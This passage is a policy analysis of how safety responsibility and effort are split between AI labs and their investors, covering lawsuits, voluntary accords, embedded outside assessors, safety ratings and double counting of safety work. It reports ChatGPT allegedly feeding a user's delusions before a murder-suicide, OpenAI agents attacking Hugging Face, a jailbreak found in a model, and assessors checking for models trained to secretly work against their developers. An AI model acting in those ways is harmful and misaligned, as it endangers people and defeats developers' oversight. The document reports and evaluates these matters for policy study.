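These laws leave it mostly to the courts to decide who pays an injured person. The case that most directly tests an investor's role concerns a killing in Greenwich, Connecticut.

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her executor, First County Bank, sued in a California state court in San Francisco that December. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports the families' central claim that ChatGPT fed Soelberg's delusions, including his belief that his mother was spying on him.

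The bank also sued Microsoft. The Associated Press reported that the complaint accuses Microsoft of approving the 2024 release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT, which ran on the GPT-4o model, despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the filings. Microsoft did not immediately comment.

The case has moved slowly since. The state court joined it with about a dozen others that accuse OpenAI of selling a defective product. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the motion behind that grouping, which began with eight cases, five of them over deaths. Soelberg's own estate is suing OpenAI separately in federal court. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss that suit because whether ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg to hurt someone else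 was not quite the same question as whether it encouraged him to hurt himself. His ruling let the state and federal suits proceed at the same time, but did not decide whether the model caused either death or whether Microsoft shares the blame.

Adams differs from most of the other victims in these cases because she was harmed through somebody else's conversations. Reed and colleagues call such a person a "recipient", someone who suffers from an AI's action but had no part in producing it. This weakens one of OpenAI's usual defences. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI blamed the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, on his "misuse" of ChatGPT. OpenAI could make the same argument about Soelberg but not about Adams, his mother.

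The claim against Microsoft is also unusual. OpenAI supplied ChatGPT to Soelberg, so the bank cannot treat Microsoft as the seller of a faulty product. It has to show that Microsoft had a real say in the release and used it carelessly. That may depend on whether GPT-4o needed the joint board's consent. If it did, the bank has a much stronger argument, but if the board could only comment, "approving" is an overstatement. The board's records should show which power it had, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways for outsiders to get them.

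A win for the bank might discourage other investors from helping to make release decisions, because their lawyers would notice that reviewing the model had exposed Microsoft to liability. Amazon, which has no known seat on any body that approves Claude, would look prudent. A court could reduce this effect by making a company liable for ignoring a danger it knew about, or for selling a model without reasonable checks, so that a company could not protect itself by avoiding review.

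### Other suits that test shared liability

Another court has already allowed a similar claim to proceed. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google in Florida after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss her claims that Google had supplied a component of the product and helped Character.AI cause harm. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how much responsibility Google bore. The ruling shows only that a large technology company may have to defend itself in court over a partner's chatbot.

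Courts have also had to decide whether a company that supplies software or the business that uses it is responsible for harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) cites two cases. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false information from its chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In California, a federal judge allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent and could itself be liable for discrimination. Together, the cases suggest that a bank using Claude could not simply blame Anthropic, and that Anthropic might be liable too.

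In the New York copyright cases, authors and publishers have sued both Microsoft and OpenAI over the use of books and articles to train models. Constantin reports that Microsoft asked for judgment in its favour partly because an expert found only 24 matching passages in 8.2 million conversations with Copilot. Microsoft was defending the output of its own product, not of ChatGPT. These suits are not about safety, but a company that wants to answer only for its own stage would naturally argue the same way in a safety case.

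California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Blycha and colleagues describe the case as a test of whether an AI provider's safeguards were adequate. That description fits because OpenAI was testing its own agents. If an agent built by Microsoft on an OpenAI model had caused the damage, it would be harder to bring a suit against just one company.

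The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will soon make such claims simpler for the injured person. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective model makes a Copilot product defective, the victim could in principle claim the whole loss from either Microsoft or OpenAI, leaving the two companies to settle how to divide it. The victim would still have to prove a defect and an injury of a kind the directive covers, such as physical harm or medically recognised psychological damage.

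### The White House accord and the embedded assessors

Voluntary promises could cover investors that the frontier-AI laws miss, but the main recent ones hardly do. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is not legally enforceable. According to press reports, they were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The group includes both partner labs but only one of their three main investors, Google, which also develops its own frontier models. The other two, Microsoft and Amazon, had therefore made no promise under the accord about the models they resell, though either could sign later.

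OpenAI has linked the accord to a new programme of outside checks. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with four research organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their staff get access to internal models, test results and some of OpenAI's researchers, which is much closer access than outside testers usually have. None of the four is an investor that resells OpenAI's models.

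The first assessments will focus on models that OpenAI is training or using internally, according to the company's announcement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months there looking for signs that training rewarded a model for secretly working against its developers and checking whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

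It is not clear that any of this extends to Azure or Bedrock. A fault the assessors find in a model's weights would matter on every cloud, so Microsoft and Amazon could benefit from the published reports. But they could not tell from the reports whether Azure's filters work, whether AWS staff recognise a new attack, or whether a customer's changes have weakened the model.

Critics think the access is too narrow even within OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors could ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the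 relationships over time.

The rules on publication matter more to an investor. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers when such limits affect its conclusions. Microsoft would then know that something was missing and could ask OpenAI about it, but OpenAI would still decide what to disclose.

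Transluce and OpenAI plan to run a second assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results affect release decisions, which is closer to what an investor needs to know. thezvi complains that none of the four current projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This is probably the most serious omission for a company that relies on those commitments when it decides to sell a model.

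### The case for one responsible developer

Accepting some of these gaps may be safer than giving two companies overlapping duties. If OpenAI alone is responsible for a model, its managers know that nobody else will catch their mistakes, and the public knows whom to blame.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security, argued in 2004 that adding guards can make a site less secure. The guards may all fail for the same reason, each may slack off because the others are there, and managers may take bigger risks because they feel well protected. Companies that review AI models could have similar problems.

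Suppose a careful safety team misses one dangerous fault in five. If a second team is equally careful and its mistakes are independent of the first team's, both will miss only one fault in 25. But if each team relaxes because the other exists, and each now misses half the faults, both will miss one in four, which is worse than a single careful team. If two careful teams run the same tests and overlook the same faults, they do twice the work and still miss one in five.

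These figures are invented, and nobody has published the data needed to replace them. There is some evidence on each side. The joint board did not prevent the India test, and Microsoft could have treated the earlier joint red teaming as reassurance enough. But Amazon, which did not share responsibility for the release, found something in Fable 5 that Anthropic had either missed or judged acceptable. An outsider who checks a model independently and has no vote on the launch is less tempted to relax.

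The argument for making one company responsible is strongest for the decision to release a model, because the lab has most of the evidence and can hold the model back everywhere. The argument is much weaker after the launch. OpenAI could accept full responsibility for Astra and still be unable to see that thieves were using a hospital's Azure keys. Requiring Microsoft to warn OpenAI about serious attacks would give Microsoft a job that OpenAI cannot do, without making it less clear who was responsible for releasing Astra.

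## Whether the same safety work is counted twice

A customer who wants to know how much safety work lies behind an OpenAI model on Azure could add what Microsoft reports to what OpenAI reports, but the total will be too high if some work appears in both. Double counting can happen in three ways: both companies may report the same joint test, an investor may take credit for work it funded at the lab, or a company may list one safeguard as two layers of protection.

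Repeating a test is different from counting the same work twice. If OpenAI and Microsoft each spend a month attacking the same model, the total should include two months' work, even if they find the same faults and the second month was of little use.

### Joint tests and programmes

The red teaming of GPT-4 in 2022 is the most likely example of a joint test that both companies report. Microsoft counts it as part of its safety work on Bing and described it again in its 2023 submission to the UK government, which it wanted officials to read alongside OpenAI's. An official who listed the red teaming in each submission could easily have counted the same sessions twice.

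Microsoft's papers show only that the two companies tested the model together. If OpenAI left the joint sessions out of its own account, adding the two accounts would not count them twice. Microsoft's own experts also carried out "numerous rounds" of red teaming on the Bing chatbot. Microsoft kept these separate from the joint tests, and they count as its work alone. It gives no hours or staff numbers for either, so the size of any overlap is unknown.

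In July 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared practices. Microsoft mentions the launch under information sharing and again under research. The other three founders could legitimately mention it too, so a careless tally across all four companies could count the forum several times.

In one confirmed case, the same programme is listed under two companies, but they are rival labs rather than an investor and its partner lab. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asks experts to grade AI developers on safety, lists a joint Anthropic and OpenAI mentoring scheme for safety researchers under both companies. Both deserve credit for it, but a count of such schemes should include it only once.

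Outside testing can also be counted twice, because a lab and its tester may both publish accounts of the same evaluation. OpenAI told the institute that it prints excerpts from testers' reports in its system cards, and that testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute have also published work independently.

### Work an investor pays for

Suppose an investor gives a lab $100 million to spend on safety research. The investor announces a $100 million commitment to safety, and the lab later reports spending $100 million on safety research. Both statements are true, but they describe the same $100 million. The investor deserves some credit, because the research might not have happened without the money, but paying for research and doing it should be listed separately.

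Microsoft's submissions contain no clear example of this mistake. In 2023, under the heading of responsible development, Microsoft mentioned that OpenAI was building new models on Azure's supercomputers, but it referred readers to OpenAI for how OpenAI managed the risks. When Microsoft described its testing to the OECD in 2025, it wrote about its own red team, tools and safety framework and did not claim OpenAI's work. Whether Amazon or Google has ever claimed Anthropic's safety work as its own is an open question.

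Double counting would be hard to catch because investors rarely set money aside for safety alone. A lab spends most of the money on computing and salaries, and outsiders can't tell what share went to safety. Some of the money also returns to the investor. If Anthropic uses Google's money to run safety tests on Google's computers, it has run only one set of tests, even if several announcements mention them.

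### One safeguard listed as two

Companies often describe their safeguards as layers. A second layer helps only if it can stop something that got through the first. If Microsoft puts the same filter on Azure and in a Copilot assistant that runs there, a harmful answer that gets past the filter in one place will probably get past it in the other.

Microsoft mentions content filters in the Azure, Bing and copyright passages of its 2023 submission, but this repetition is probably not double counting. Microsoft designed additional filters for Bing's chat feature, so the chatbot had some protection of its own. In the copyright passage, Microsoft says it has already introduced many of the techniques. These documents contain no confirmed case of one filter presented as two.

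Microsoft's testing tool PyRIT could lead to a less obvious kind of double counting. The tool takes an attack written by a person, produces variations on it and uses content filters to score the model's answers. If the product uses the same filter to block harmful answers, any that the filter misses would reach the user, and PyRIT would score them as harmless. The product team could then report both a filter and a successful test, although both depended on the same filter. Microsoft doesn't say whether its teams ever use one filter for both jobs, but it also uses human testers, which reduces the danger.

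Research and funding can appear twice as well. Microsoft lists a joint study with OpenAI on image-generating models under both transparency and research. The Future of Life Institute lists $7.5 million that OpenAI promised to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, under both OpenAI's strategy for extreme risks and its support for outside researchers. Both entries feed into the same grade, though the reviewers may have noticed the repetition and given OpenAI credit only once.

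### Correcting the total

The correction for joint work is a subtraction:

combined effort = lab's effort + investor's effort − shared effort

In an invented example, a lab reports 100 staff-years of safety work, where one staff-year is one person working full time for a year, and its investor reports 60. Both figures include all 20 staff-years of a joint project, so the combined effort is 100 + 60 − 20 = 140 staff-years, not 160.

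Suppose that 12 of the 20 staff-years came from the lab's employees and 8 from the investor's:

| Staff-years (invented) | Lab | Investor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done alone | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Own employees' time on the joint project | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Actual effort | 92 | 48 | 140 |
| Reported effort, if each claims the whole project | 100 | 60 | 160 |

The subtraction is right only if both companies counted everyone on the joint project. If each had counted only its own employees, they would have reported 92 and 48, which add up to 140, and subtracting 20 would give 120, which is too low. An analyst therefore needs to know how each company counted, as well as how large the joint project was.

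Without that information, an analyst can only set limits on the total. If the lab reports 100 and the investor reports 60, the true total could be as high as 160, if none of the work overlaps, or as low as 100, if the lab's figure already includes everything the investor did. Microsoft and OpenAI have not published these two figures for GPT-4.

The calculation could be longer for Anthropic because it has several investors. If Anthropic, Amazon and Google each reported the whole of one joint project, the sum would include it three times, and the analyst would have to remove two copies.

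### What a second check adds

Even a correct total does not show how many faults the work found. Two companies could spend 140 staff-years looking in the same places.

Suppose again, for illustration, that the lab's review and the investor's review each miss 20% of serious faults. If the reviews are independent, only 4% of serious faults get past both. Out of 1,000 serious faults, the lab alone would miss 200, while the two companies together would miss 40.

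Now suppose the investor simply accepts the lab's finding in three quarters of cases and does its own review in the rest. The share that both miss is:

0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 4% = 16%

Of the 1,000 faults, 160 get through. The investor's reviews catch 40 faults that the lab missed, but would have caught 160 if they had covered everything. A customer who sees approvals from two companies might assume that only 4% of serious faults get through, when the real figure is 16%.

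This calculation assumes that the cases the investor reviews contain a quarter of the serious faults. The investor could catch more by choosing the riskiest cases. If the same number of reviews covered half of the serious faults, the share of faults missed by both companies would be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12%, and the investor would catch 80 of the faults that the lab missed instead of 40. This is also a reason to have a critical rating from OpenAI trigger Microsoft's own tests.

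Real reviews are unlikely to be fully independent. If the investor uses the lab's test questions, or the same AI model to grade the answers, the share that both miss moves back towards 20%, even if the investor tests every model.

A second check can also delay more harmless products. Suppose each company's review wrongly flags 10% of harmless products, and a flag from either company delays the launch. Two independent reviews would then delay 19% of harmless products. That may be acceptable when checking whether a model helps people build biological weapons, but it would be excessive for a small change to a spelling tool.

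### Which investors the ratings cover

The Future of Life Institute published its latest index in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon was among the nine. The institute mainly chooses companies that have released the most capable models, based partly on a public leaderboard from April 2026, and it includes companies from North America, Europe and Asia. Its criteria do not include whether a company sells another company's model.

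Google is the only one of the three investors with a grade, under the name of its AI subsidiary, Google DeepMind.

| Company | Overall grade | Visible effect of a partner's work |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No grade | None |
| Amazon | No grade | None |
| Google, as Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | No credit for Anthropic's safety work, but criticism over Character.AI |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | No credit for Microsoft's safety work |
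| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | No credit for Amazon's or Google's safety work |

The institute's report gives OpenAI a C+ in one passage but a C in its scorecard. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also gives the grade as a C.

Microsoft and Amazon therefore neither gain nor lose from their partners' work. Google gets no visible credit for funding Anthropic, the company with the highest grade, but reviewers held the wrongful-death lawsuits over Character.AI's chatbot against Google DeepMind. Giving Google some of the blame is reasonable because of its close ties to Character.AI. Giving it credit for Anthropic is harder to justify, since Google does not control Anthropic's releases. Still, if a partner's failures can lower an investor's grade, the institute should explain how close a partnership must be to count. It is unclear how much the lawsuits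 affected Google DeepMind's C for current harms, because each reviewer decided how much weight to give the evidence.

The institute does not add companies' grades together, so joint work cannot inflate a combined score, but it could still distort comparisons between companies. If two companies each received full credit for one shared programme, they would look better than a third company that had done as much work as either of them but had worked alone.

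Comparisons of safety frameworks carry a different risk, which is that customers may misunderstand whose rules cover a model. The institute grades these frameworks using indicators developed by SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ranking of them. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Each company writes its own framework, so two of them are unlikely to get credit for the same document. But if Microsoft's framework received a good grade, an Azure customer might think that both Microsoft's and OpenAI's rules applied to an OpenAI model, when in most cases only OpenAI's would.

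The institute plans to cover more companies. Microsoft announced its seven in-house models after the April leaderboard and could qualify if later models are good enough. Reviewers would then have to decide whether a joint test with OpenAI should improve both companies' grades.

### Work credited to neither company

An analyst who overcorrects for double counting can leave out joint work entirely. In the invented example, removing the joint project from both companies' figures leaves 80 + 40 = 120 staff-years, which omits the 20 staff-years that people at both companies spent on the project.

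Something similar can happen in the ratings, because an investor's tests of its partner's model don't fit the usual categories. The Future of Life Institute distinguishes a developer's internal tests from external tests by independent experts, and Microsoft's tests of an OpenAI model are neither. In its survey, the institute asked about testers without financial or governance ties to the developer. OpenAI named eight organisations. Microsoft was not among them, but the question excluded investors, so this is poor evidence that Microsoft tested nothing.

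The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its grades on 3 June 2026, before Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, so the grades don't cover Amazon's discovery of the jailbreak in that model. A later edition could count the episode against Anthropic as a safety incident, but Amazon would get no credit for finding the jailbreak unless the institute began grading Amazon too.

Safeguards that a cloud company adds are also easy to miss. The institute uses benchmarks that test developers' main models, so the results probably reflect little of Microsoft's filtering on Azure or Google Cloud's monitoring of Claude customers. A bank that buys the model through a careful cloud company may therefore have more protection than the lab's grade suggests, or less if the bank turns the filters down.

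The institute set out to grade developers, and it has a good reason to keep its scope narrow. If it gave credit for a partner's work, a company with weak safety practices could improve its grade by investing in a careful lab. But customers can't treat OpenAI's grade as a grade for every service that sells OpenAI's models.

### What the companies would have to disclose

In its survey, the institute asks developers how many technical staff work mainly on safety research and tells them to count each person only once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered "10+". The instruction prevents a company from counting one researcher in two teams, but two companies can still each claim the whole of a joint project.

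For a sound count, the lab and the investor would each have to disclose the following for every major model:

- **Staff by stage:** how much time its own employees spent on safety at the model, platform and application stages, with contractors listed separately
- **Joint work:** the name of each shared test, review or programme, and how much time each company contributed
- **Tests repeated independently:** which of the lab's tests the investor ran again, on what version of the model and with which filters, and whether its testers had already seen the lab's results
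- **Results accepted:** which of the lab's findings the investor relied on without testing them itself
- **Shared safeguards:** any filter or monitoring system that protects more than one stage
- **Funding:** money paid to the other company for safety work, kept separate from staff time

The two companies would also need to use the same names for joint projects. Otherwise, "GPT-4 red teaming" in one report and "early model testing" in the other could look like separate work.

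Some of these figures would be rough. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests improves both its safety and the product, and two companies might divide her time between those categories differently. Publishing staff numbers could also encourage companies to relabel ordinary product work as safety, or to hire more testers instead of better ones. Detailed test descriptions might help attackers or competitors. The companies could publish totals and let an independent auditor check the details.

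If the companies disclosed only one item, the list of independently repeated tests would be the most useful. A bank choosing a model on Azure needs to know whether Microsoft tested the model itself or accepted OpenAI's word. That matters much more to the bank than whether the two companies spent 140 staff-years or 160.
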